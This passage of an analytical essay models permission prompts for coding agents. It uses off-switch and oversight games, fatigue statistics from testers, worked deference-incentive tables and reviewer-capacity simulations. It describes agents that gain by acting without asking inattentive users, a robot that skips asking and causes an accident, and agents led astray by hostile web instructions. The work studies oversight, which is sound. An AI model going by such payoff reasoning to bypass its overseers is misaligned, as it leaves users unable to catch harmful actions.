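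### Fitting the formula to the testers

If we take Claude Code users' 97% as the overall approval rate, its log-odds are 3.48, compared with 1.85 for the testers' 86.4%. The difference gives a U/λ of about −1.6 for the dangerous command. Approvals outnumber refusals by about 32 to 1 for prompts in general and by 6.4 to 1 for dangerous commands. So the danger cut the odds of approval to a fifth, but those odds started so high that most testers still approved.

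| Testers' position in the session | Dangerous commands approved | U/λ if p is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 83% | −1.9 |
| All testers | 86.4% | −1.6 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 95% | −0.5 |

If the commands were equally harmful throughout a session, the formula would attribute the late approval rate to fatigue. The effort of attention, λ, would have to be about 3.5 times as high as it was early on. But the formula gives the same rate with λ fixed at its early value if the tester's expectation p rises slightly, from 97% to 99.2%, as it might after 50 harmless prompts. So the formula doesn't settle whether the testers were getting tired or learning that the prompts were safe.

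These numbers are only an illustration, because the 97% comes from customers and the 86.4% from paid testers. The testers' U/λ would be about −2.7 if they approved 99% of ordinary commands, and about −0.35 if they approved 90%.

The fit does not test the theory either, because one free parameter can always be chosen to match one observed rate. The formula also describes one person, while the testers' rate is an average over people who may have differed greatly in how carefully they read. A real test would be to show the same people commands at several known levels of harm and check whether the log-odds of approval fall linearly as harm increases.

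### When the theory predicts no reading at all

Sometimes the best plan is to approve everything and learn nothing. Economists describe the options that a person would ever choose as their consideration set, and here "block" drops out of it. Csaba credits the conditions for this in the standard model to Caplin, Dean and Leahy. For a permission prompt, they imply that the user should never read if

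E[exp(−U/λ)] ≤ 1

where the average is over all the prompts the user expects to see. Harmful commands push this average up and useful ones pull it down.

Suppose a routine command is worth 0.05λ and a harmful one −1.6λ, as in the fit. The user should then approve every prompt without reading it if at most about 1.2% of prompts are harmful. A coding agent's prompts could easily meet that condition, and a user who approved all of them would be perfectly rational under this theory.

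The result depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If a harmful command were worth −10λ, never reading the prompts would be best only if at most about two in a million were harmful.

The theory probably underestimates how hard it is to watch for rare disasters, though. It assumes that checking whether a command is harmful takes less effort when harmful commands are rarer, because there is less uncertainty to remove. Finding out for certain takes nearly 90 times less information per prompt when one command in 1,000 is harmful than when half are. But a programmer needs about the same ten seconds to read a command in either case. If reading time is fixed, as in the break-even calculation for reading prompts, not reading is sensible in more situations than the formula suggests.

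### Do errors disappear when the stakes are high?

The Boltzmann model predicts that errors fall quickly as rewards rise. In Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiment, making the reward 19 times as large should, with a fixed β, have made the log-odds of a correct answer 19 times as large too. The error rate would then have been about one in 700,000, but people were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

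The standard rational inattention model does no better, because its formula is the same as the Boltzmann one if the two answers looked equally likely beforehand. Csaba considers the model very restrictive, since an extra dollar of difference between two options has the same effect on the odds whether the original difference was $1 or $1 million. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) list low responsiveness to incentives among the known departures from the standard model and propose more general versions that allow for it.

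With permission prompts, high stakes may have even less effect, because someone who clicks without looking will approve deleting a company database as often as deleting a scratch file. Serious mistakes do get past manual approval. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those run with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The share in ordinary use must be far lower, since these were flagged sessions, and in some of them a saved rule may have let the action run without a prompt. The figure also doesn't show how fast errors fall as the stakes rise.

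Users may well make fewer errors when the danger is obvious, as with the plainly destructive commands in the scalex.dev game. But their error rate then depends on how dangerous a command looks, not on U.

### Do answers depend on earlier prompts?

In the Boltzmann model, a user's decision depends only on the value of the current command. Refusals fell among the testers, but this is weak evidence against that assumption because the early and late figures come from different people. The app-store experiment is better evidence because it followed the same students, who also became less likely to refuse.

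Letting β grow as people tire would make the model fit the students' answers about risky apps, but not the testers' approvals of dangerous commands. The students' approvals rose from 13% to 36%, as they would if β became 3.3 times as large. A larger β means more noise, which should bring the testers' approvals closer to 50%, yet they rose from 83% to 95%. Between early and late prompts, people became more inclined to say yes rather than more random.

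Lindner and El-Assady criticised such fixed models in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), before coding agents were common. They argue that a model of human feedback, in which they include switching an agent off, has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A user's knowledge, energy and motivation can change during an interaction, but most models used in machine learning keep the person the same throughout. This is a position paper with no new data, but approval fatigue is a good example of the kind of change it describes. They also acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly because these make learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder.

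### What a click tells the agent

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5% chance that its next command is dangerous. The user refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of good ones. In 100,000 such prompts, 500 are dangerous and 99,500 are good:

- The user approves 432 dangerous commands and 96,515 good ones, so the chance that an approved command is dangerous is 432 / 96,947, or about 0.45%.
- The user refuses 68 dangerous commands and 2,985 good ones, so the chance that a refused command is dangerous is 68 / 3,053, or about 2.2%.

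An approval therefore barely changes the agent's estimate. A refusal makes the command more than four times as likely to be dangerous, but about 98% of refused commands are still good. On average, the user's answer removes less than 2% of the agent's uncertainty about whether the command is dangerous, measured by Shannon entropy.

The next table shows what the agent should believe about other users, starting from the same 0.5%. The table's Boltzmann-rational user makes the wrong choice 3% of the time for both good and dangerous commands.

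| User | Chance of danger after approval | Chance of danger after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rational overseer | 0% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational, wrong 3% of the time | 0.016% | 14% |
| Refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of good ones | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| Refuses 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of good ones | 0.49% | 0.83% |
| Refuses 3% of commands whatever they are | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An agent that mistook the user in the third row for the one in the second would, after an approval, put the chance of danger at about 1 in 6,400 when it was really about 1 in 220. It would also treat refusals as stronger evidence of danger than they are, since most of them would have nothing to do with danger.

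Repeated approvals make the mistake worse. An agent using the Boltzmann model would cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 1,000 after the user had approved the same kind of command twice. That would be reasonable if the user had judged the command afresh each time. But if the user decided at the start of the afternoon to stop reading, fifty approvals all result from that one decision and provide no more evidence about the commands than one approval does. This supports Salerno and colleagues' warning against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

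Refusals are ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way forward when the user denies a request. The agent should not do this if the user objected to the result, but if they only disliked the method, they may want it to try another. The user could explain which it was in a short comment, which would probably be more informative than many clicks without one.

### Learning what people want from the wrong model

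The same problem arises in reward learning, where a system infers what people value from their choices. The Boltzmann model, fitted to the testers' answers, gives the dangerous command a value of +1.85β, while the attention formula, with the 97% overall approval rate, gives it −1.6λ. The testers wanted the command according to the first model but not the second. Both models reproduce the command's 86.4% approval rate exactly, so the system cannot determine from the clicks alone which is right.

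In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong model of human behaviour can distort inferences about people's goals. They simulated people with known goals and biases, such as optimism or short-sightedness, and had a program infer the goals from their behaviour. When the program wrongly treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its inference could be worse than the estimate it started with. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. The program treats this as evidence that they don't much want the distant reward.

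The program often inferred people's goals much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. When it modelled the bias correctly, some biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational people did. For example, a driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their goals, while a short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

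By analogy, a rational overseer's answers show only whether running a command is better or worse than blocking it, while a noisy overseer's approval rate can also show by how much. This advantage disappears when the user approves everything, because their answers are then the same whatever they value. Even a perfect model of their inattention could not recover their values from those answers. These experiments used only simulated people, none of whom approved out of habit.

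Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still lead to very wrong conclusions about their goals. Their worst-case proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happens to observe, a situation they consider unlikely in practice.

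The paper's more hopeful result is that the expected squared error in the inferred goals is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's behaviour. This requires a smoothness condition, roughly that making an option more valuable never makes a person less inclined to choose it. In simulations, and with data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, better models of the person led to better estimates of the goal.

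That average is a poor guide for permission prompts because it weights each situation by how often the person meets it. Suppose the model is exactly right about good commands but expects the user to approve 3% of dangerous ones, when they really approve 86.4%. The gap on dangerous commands is large, about 2.6 on the scale that Hong and colleagues use. But if only 0.5% of commands are dangerous, the average gap is just 0.013. The model would look excellent overall while predicting nearly the opposite of what the user does with dangerous commands, which matter most.

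The guarantee probably doesn't apply here anyway, because the strict form of the smoothness condition requires every choice to carry some information about every goal the system is trying to learn. But whether a user lets an agent run the tests provides no information about how much they would mind losing their photos.

### Models with limited attention

Some researchers account for attention when they infer preferences from behaviour. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) tested whether any set of preferences, combined with a cost of attention, could explain how groups of viewers commented on and rated videos. For most groups it could, and the researchers then estimated the preferences and used them to predict behaviour. The study shows that the theory can fit real data, but it can't show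 that the theory recovers what people want, because nobody knows the viewers' true preferences.

More recent work suggests that uneven attention is the main difficulty. Reward models for chatbots learn from people choosing the better of two answers. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), if people pay equal attention to everything, the system learns the right preferences on a different scale. If they attend to some features more than others, there may be no single scale of value that fits their choices. A user who checks every deletion but approves every script without reading it is attending unevenly, so a system that learned from their clicks could wrongly infer that they consider scripts safer than deletions.

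Another approach keeps the Boltzmann model but does not treat all answers as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the rationality parameter so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons.) For permission prompts, this could mean giving little weight to the fiftieth approval of the afternoon. That would limit the damage, but every approval would still count slightly in the command's favour, so with enough approvals from people who were not reading, the system would still infer that they wanted the command. To avoid this, it would also need an estimate of how often the user says yes regardless of what the prompt contains.

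## Does an inattentive user weaken the agent's reason to ask?

A user who approves almost everything gives an agent little reason to ask, because the answer rarely changes what happens. In the off-switch game, the deference incentive, Δ, is close to zero with such a user. It falls far below zero only with an overseer who also stops good actions.

### When the robot already knows the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first consider a robot that is certain of U, the action's value to the human. There is then nothing to average over, and the definition of Δ reduces to

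Δ = π(U)U − max(U, 0)

If U is positive, this equals −U(1 − π(U)), which is the loss from the human sometimes stopping a good action. If U is negative, it equals −|U|π(U), the loss from the human sometimes allowing a bad one. Neither can be above zero. Hence Corollary 1, which states that asking is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the human is rational. (The paper's proof prints the two cases the wrong way round, but the corollary is correct.)

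The toddler in the self-driving car illustrates this. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to preschool, and the toddler might press the off switch for any reason or none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that even if something were wrong with the driving, a toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond properly. They add that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

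An inattentive programmer who approves everything never presses the off switch. Their answer tells the car as little as the toddler's does, but it doesn't stop the car when it should keep going. If the robot knows an action is good, this programmer always gives the right answer, so Δ, the robot's incentive to ask, is exactly zero.

### Uncertainty against error

Usually the robot is unsure of U. Theorem 2 assumes that its belief is a bell curve and gives

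Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- μ is the mean of the robot's belief about U. Its size, |μ|, is how much better the robot's own best guess looks than the alternative.
- σ² is the variance of that belief, so it is larger when the robot is less sure.
- π′ is the slope of the human's policy, meaning how much the chance of approval rises for each extra unit of value. E[π′] is its average over the robot's belief.
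- Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, in which the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, a correction is a refusal. If μ is negative, it is an approval.

The proof uses the fact that E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′] when U is normally distributed. When μ is positive, the robot could get μ by acting alone, so the net benefit of asking is σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance of a refusal. When μ is negative, the robot could get zero by switching off, so the net benefit of asking is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π].

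The term |μ|Pr(C) is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were unrelated to the action's value. The term σ²E[π′] is the robot's expected gain from the human's answers depending on that value. This gain equals the covariance between approval and value, and in that form the result holds for any belief, not only a normal distribution. With the toddler, σ² is small and the slope π′ is close to zero, so the gain offsets almost none of the expected loss from a random press.

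For a Boltzmann-rational overseer, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β, which is low if the person is either very noisy or very predictable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a predictable person who will almost always switch the robot off. Someone who almost always says yes is just as predictable, but when the action looks good, asking them loses almost none of μ, while asking the first person loses nearly all of it.

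### Bad overseers of different kinds

Suppose an action looks good on average, so that μ is positive. If the user approves everything, the slope and the chance of a correction are both zero, so both terms disappear and the agent is indifferent between asking and acting. Any drawback to asking, however small, then makes the agent prefer to act. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues more generally that an agent may not defer if it is not certain to learn people's actual preferences by doing so.

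Asking is worse when the user refuses at random. If they refuse a share r of actions regardless of value, Δ is −rμ. The Boltzmann model's most careless human decides by coin flip, so asking loses half of μ. The model therefore exaggerates the damage from asking a careless user who habitually clicks yes.

Anthropic's testers probably refused dangerous commands somewhat more often than safe ones, and asking someone like that can be slightly better than acting alone.

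### A worked example

Suppose an agent's next command is harmful with probability q, in which case running it costs the user H. Otherwise it is worth B. The user refuses a share c of harmful commands and a share f of good ones, and each question costs k. Acting alone is worth (1 − q)B − qH, and asking is worth (1 − q)(1 − f)B − q(1 − c)H − k. When acting alone is at least as good as dropping the command, the difference is

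Δ = qcH − (1 − q)fB − k

Asking the user prevents harm when the user blocks a bad command, but it also loses the benefit of any good command the user wrongly refuses, and asking is itself a burden.

This example uses invented values of 0.5% for q, 100 for H, 1 for B and zero for k. The testers' catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment. The false-refusal rate is set at 3%, which is about the share of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse.

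| Overseer | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | 0.500 |
| Wrong 3% of the time in both directions | 97% | 3% | 0.455 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.055 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 3% | 0.038 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | −0.005 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | −0.015 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | −0.248 |

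If one unit is a dollar, then among 1,000 such commands five are harmful. The average tester would catch 0.68 harmful commands, saving $68, and would refuse about 30 good ones, losing $30. The net gain is $38, compared with $500 for a rational overseer, so inattention removes more than 90% of the agent's reason to ask. At the catch rate seen after 50 or more prompts, the savings fall to $25, less than the $30 lost.

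The sign of that last negative value depends on uncertain assumptions. At the 5% catch rate, Δ would be positive if the testers' real false-refusal rate, which is unknown, were below about 2.5%. Δ would also be positive, at 0.010, if each mistaken refusal lost only half of B because the agent found another way to do the step. Under any of these assumptions, Δ is far smaller than it would be with a rational overseer.

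### What asking costs

The cost of the user's time can easily outweigh a small Δ. At $60 an hour, a two-second glance at a prompt costs about 3 cents. If B is a dollar, that lowers the average tester's Δ from 0.038 to about 0.005. Spending ten seconds costs 17 cents and lowers Δ to −0.13. In this example, a user who spends ten seconds on every prompt is worth asking only if they catch more than about 39% of harmful commands.

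*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one person's limited attention. It assigns one penalty to each interruption, another to the time the person takes to answer, and a third to every period in which the task remains unfinished. A user who clicks without reading saves most of the answering time, but the prompt still interrupts them, and the agent still waits if they are away. The total penalty is therefore smaller for an inattentive user than for a careful one, but it is seldom zero.

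*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a related trade-off. Freedman and Gleave argue that people judge small, simple actions more accurately than long plans, so a designer could make the overseer more reliable by having the agent ask about one step at a time. But the feedback required then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their example is a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. They consider it practically useless, even though it would probably never do anything its owner did not want. They do not model fatigue, which would reduce the accuracy that the extra questions were meant to improve.

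### When dropping the command is better

The comparison changes when the danger is greater. With H at 100 and B at 1, acting alone has a negative expected value once the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 101, or about 0.99%. The agent's best alternative to asking is then to drop the command, which is worth zero, so

Δ = (1 − q)(1 − f)B − q(1 − c)H − k

Suppose the chance of harm is 2%. Acting alone is worth −1.02 and asking the average tester is worth −0.78, so dropping the command, which is worth 0, is better than either. Asking a rational overseer would be worth 0.98 on average, because they would run the good commands and stop the rest. So when a command is dangerous enough, an inattentive user gives the agent reason to drop it without asking, rather than to act alone, because the user would probably approve it.

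For each overseer, asking is worthwhile only within a range of probabilities. The agent should act below that range and drop the command above it. The following ranges assume H = 100, B = 1, a 3% false-refusal rate and no penalty for asking.

| Catch rate | Asking starts to pay when the chance of harm is | Asking stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.18% | 1.16% |
| 13.6% | 0.22% | 1.11% |
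| 5% | 0.60% | 1.01% |

With a rational overseer, the range runs all the way from 0% to 100%.

Doctors face the same problem with imperfect tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should rule the disease out without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat it without testing if the probability is above the upper one, and test only if it falls in between. A permission prompt is like a test that very often misses the disease, so it's useful only when the decision is already close.

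Varying the harm, H, gives a similar pattern. If the chance of harm stays at 0.5%, asking the average tester is worthwhile when H is between about 44 and 223. Below that range, the loss from mistaken refusals exceeds the harm the tester prevents. Above it, the tester lets through too much harm, and the agent does better to drop the command.

A cost of asking, k, narrows these ranges and can eliminate them. Asking helps most when acting and dropping the command are equally good, because the agent then has no reason to prefer either. At that point (1 − q)B equals qH, and both are a little less than B in this example, so either formula for Δ gives roughly (c − f)B − k. For the average tester, c − f is 10.6 percentage points, so asking is never worthwhile if k is more than about a tenth of the value of a good command. With the catch rate seen after 50 or more prompts, the limit is a fiftieth.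 If the user refuses harmful commands no more often than good ones, asking is never worthwhile.

These statements concern payoffs in the game, where dropping a command is always possible and q is the agent's honest estimate. They don't establish whether a real agent may act on a low Δ.

### A human who may choose wrongly

The formula in the worked example is a special case of a result from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They considered bell-curve beliefs and the Boltzmann policy unrealistic and wanted a result that needed neither. Because game theory normally requires every player to be rational, they represented a human who errs as a rational one whose preferences are sometimes reversed. This works because, with only two options, the wrong choice is the best choice under reversed preferences.

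Their main theorem shows that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers. These are, with their values from the worked example in parentheses, the probability that the action is good (1 − q), its average value if good (B), its average value if bad (−H), and the probability that the human answers correctly when the action is good (1 − f) and when it is bad (c).

This result covers a user who skips reading, because it allows the human to be more reliable about good actions than about bad ones. Someone who approves everything is right about every good command and wrong about every harmful one, which a model with a single error rate can't represent. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a single rate when it recreates the off-switch game with a human who acts rationally with a fixed probability. In the worked example, a user with the average tester's catch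 rate would answer 96.6% of prompts correctly, since nearly all prompts are harmless. Using 96.6% as the chance of a correct answer for both harmless and harmful commands would put Δ at 0.45, about twelve times its actual value.

The five numbers are enough only if the chance of a correct answer does not depend on how much is at stake. Suppose half of harmful commands do 20 units of harm and half do 180, so the average is still 100. If a user catches 27.2% of the smaller harms and none of the larger ones, their overall catch rate is 13.6% and Δ is −0.016. If they catch 27.2% of the larger harms and none of the smaller ones, the overall rate is the same but Δ is 0.093. Δ therefore depends on a catch rate that weights each command by the harm it would do. Players of the scalex.dev game were better at spotting plainly destructive commands, which suggests that the weighted rate could be higher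 than the simple one where severe harm is obvious. It could be lower where severe harm looks routine.

### Noise, and options the human cannot compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon find it counterintuitive to treat a fallible human as someone who minimises their own utility. The description is odd for a user who clicks without reading, since they don't want their files deleted. It still gives the right payoffs, as long as we don't read it as a claim about what the user wants.

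Their alternative, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, starts with the human making a number of choices between pairs of options. The robot learns from these what the human values and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. When the human compares two options, random noise with a bell-curve distribution shifts the value of each. The results largely agree with the original paper's:

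- If the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If the human is noisy and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If the human is noisy and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on how much of each there is.

A robot defers to a noisy human only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned from 30 noisy choices and kept only its best estimate never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if communicating carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human.

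With a user who approves everything, an agent that knows a command is good is still indifferent when asking has no downside, and should act when it has one. The rule for a noisy human and an uncertain robot does not carry over to this user, because in that model the noise matters less as the stakes rise. In the worked example, a user noisy enough to refuse 3% of commands worth 1 would almost never approve one worth −100. Δ would be about 0.47, nearly as high as with a rational overseer. An agent that relied on this model would see the most reason to ask about the commands that do the most damage when approved.

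In another version, the human can't tell two options apart when their values differ by less than a certain amount. The human then picks both, and the robot treats the payoff as a pair of possible values, each reduced by a small penalty for imprecision. A robot that is certain of the values should not ask when they are that close. A robot that is uncertain has to compare a pair of payoffs with a single number, and the paper gives two ways to do so. The cautious way requires even the worse payoff to match the robot's best alternative to asking, while the lenient way requires only the better payoff to match it.

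A user who does not read could be seen as an extreme case, in which all commands look alike to the user. The pair then consists of what the agent would get by acting and what it would get by doing nothing, each minus the penalty. Even the better of the two is less than the agent could get alone, so the agent should never ask under either rule. The same conclusion holds for a user who approves everything, if asking slightly reduces what the agent gets. Benavoli and colleagues had a milder case in mind. Their running example is a cook choosing between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter.

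They also allow the human to have several conflicting goals, such as speed and safety. This barely changes their conclusions, although they expect the robot to defer more often because several goals are harder to learn than one. That result concerns someone who has looked at the options and cannot rank them, so it has little bearing on an inattentive user.

### When the user expects nothing to be wrong

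The analysis so far assumes that the user's habits are fixed. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead models checking as a choice. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct the proposed action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

If the human trusts, an agent that asks makes itself worse off and changes nothing. The same is true of a human who oversees an agent that never asks. So never asking and never checking can be a stable outcome, because neither side gains by changing alone, even when both would gain by changing together.

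In Overman and Bayati's simulations, the agent and the simulated human avoided this trap. The agent crossed a grid containing lava, and the human could replace a proposed step with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end each side was intervening about 28% of the time. But the penalty for entering lava was 500 times the penalty for asking. Both sides also began by intervening about half the time, so each had many chances to discover that checking helped. An agent whose user approves 97% of prompts gets few such chances.

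Their main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off. In this model, skipping the question does no harm to a user who isn't checking. But the theorem holds the human's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't cover whether the user could have learned to check.

An overseer can also have sensible reasons for not checking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, so the retrieval would be worth −840 to the operator. If the shelf were sound, it would be worth 430. The operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the retrieval worth 49 on average, so she would let it go ahead even if asked. The robot expects this, and asking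 would reduce the payoff by 100, so it retrieves the item without asking and the stack falls.

If both had understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would have known from the question to stop it. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 per retrieval on average, given how often a hazard occurs and the chance that the operator would not mind the outcome. The accident also depends on the game letting the robot only act or ask. In the off-switch game, it could have left the item on the shelf, which would have been the better choice unless the robot thought the operator might value the retrieval very highly despite the hazard.

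The operator in this example isn't tired or careless. She would stop the robot if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%, but being asked doesn't change her estimate. Permission prompts that follow fixed rules have the same weakness. If a coding agent asks about every test run, a prompt gives its user no reason to think the command is dangerous.

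## Does asking less often, or asking someone else, work better?

Asking less often helps only if the agent skips the right questions. The one-shot off-switch game doesn't model how each prompt may reduce the attention the overseer gives to later ones, and that loss can outweigh the prompt's benefit.

The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the prompts caused the whole fall, each one lowered the rate by about 0.24 percentage points. Suppose, as in the worked example for Δ, that every command has a 0.5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and that 50 more prompts will follow. Showing one extra prompt now would then cause the user to miss, on average, another 50 × 0.0024 × 0.5 = 0.06 units of harm later. Asking a fresh user gains only 0.055 units, so the prompt isn't worth showing. A command with a 0.9% chance of harm would still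 be worth a prompt, because asking about it gains 0.12 units.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds this loss into a simulation. A program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

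r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches every problem in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, until it levels off at 20% after 40 more reviews.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of which called for approval or blocking.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the human reviews everything |
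|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is therefore highest when the reviewer checks far fewer than all actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to anyone's behaviour, and says this result follows from that assumption. The assumed reviewer is also much better than Anthropic's testers. Even when exhausted, it catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than the testers caught when they were freshest.

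The peak also depends on the guard's risk scores. If the guard picked actions at random, reviewing everything would be safest, because each extra review would have at least a 20% chance of catching the action if it was harmful. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of them harmful, and C is 25. A person who reviews all 200 has a 38% chance of catching the harmful one. Reviewing only the 25 that the guard scores as riskiest is safer if the harmful action is among them more than 38% of the time. With random selection, it would be among them 12.5% of the time.

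Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system learns when to pass an image to an expert whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and drops towards 50%. The system did better than methods that treat accuracy as constant, but these experts were simulated too. They recover only between sessions, so we can't tell from the results whether spreading prompts out over a day would help.

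### Fewer prompts, same habits

Experiments with real people are less encouraging. Yan's participants blocked no more overreach when they saw 10 or 11 prompts instead of 18. The students in the app-store experiment became less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day.

These results are consistent with the capacity model, since even 18 prompts would be within a capacity of 25, but they cast doubt on its assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. If a fresh user catches 17% of dangerous commands, removing prompts can at best bring a tired user back to 17%. Removing prompts still saves time, but any large gain in safety has to come from changing what people approve, how much damage a mistake can do, or who does the checking.

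### Approving a plan and its limits

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they evidently give plans some thought. With a plan, users also make one decision instead of dozens, and they make it before the agent has done anything irreversible. But the agent can depart from the plan, for instance after reading hostile instructions on a web page.

A plan may also leave out important limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but it didn't specify whose, and an agent proposed deleting another user's files. The researchers then added limits to each request, such as allowing the agent to delete only files that belong to a certain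 person and project. In 384 reruns, no agent proposed an action outside those limits.

The researchers took these statements from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a user would have to think of the right limits in advance. Passi and Singh describe how hard this is in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. When instructions were brief, the agent filled in the scientific method itself, sometimes wrongly, but detailed instructions took so much work that they removed much of the benefit of delegating the task.

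### Prompts that state the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tried to make the prompt itself more useful. They tested four designs with 20 volunteers each: the conventional prompt, the full log and two others.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
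| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the report.csv case, the last design shows the user that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The user's original restriction appears above this information, and the user decides whether sending the attachment would violate it.

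Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them better may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Better organisation made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either design. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

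The better prompt also takes about 17 seconds longer to answer than the short description, which costs 28 cents at $60 an hour, but people catch 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests with it. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the extra time pays off only when the average loss from a harmful request is above about $900, even before counting the additional safe requests that people refuse. The prompt is therefore better suited to a few risky actions than to every test run.

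To produce these prompts, software has to trace where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 scripted violations. When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless runs. The monitor relies on a complete record of what the agent did, which real systems may not provide. Hossain and colleagues suggest using the monitor for clear cases and asking people when there is too little evidence.

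### Limiting the damage

A sandbox or an undo button reduces H, the harm a bad command does, and works whether or not the user is paying attention. If a mistake costs $2 instead of $100, a command with a 0.5% chance of going wrong has an expected loss of one cent, which is less than the cost of even a two-second glance at a prompt, about three cents.

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox isolates commands from the network and the rest of the file system, so users see fewer approval prompts. Anthropic considers this safe but a lot of work, because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

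Reversible actions don't need such a barrier. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review because the user can inspect the changes later through version control, which keeps a history of the project's files. This doesn't protect work that the user hasn't yet committed, and no undo function can take back a password that the agent has sent to a stranger.

### How auto mode decides

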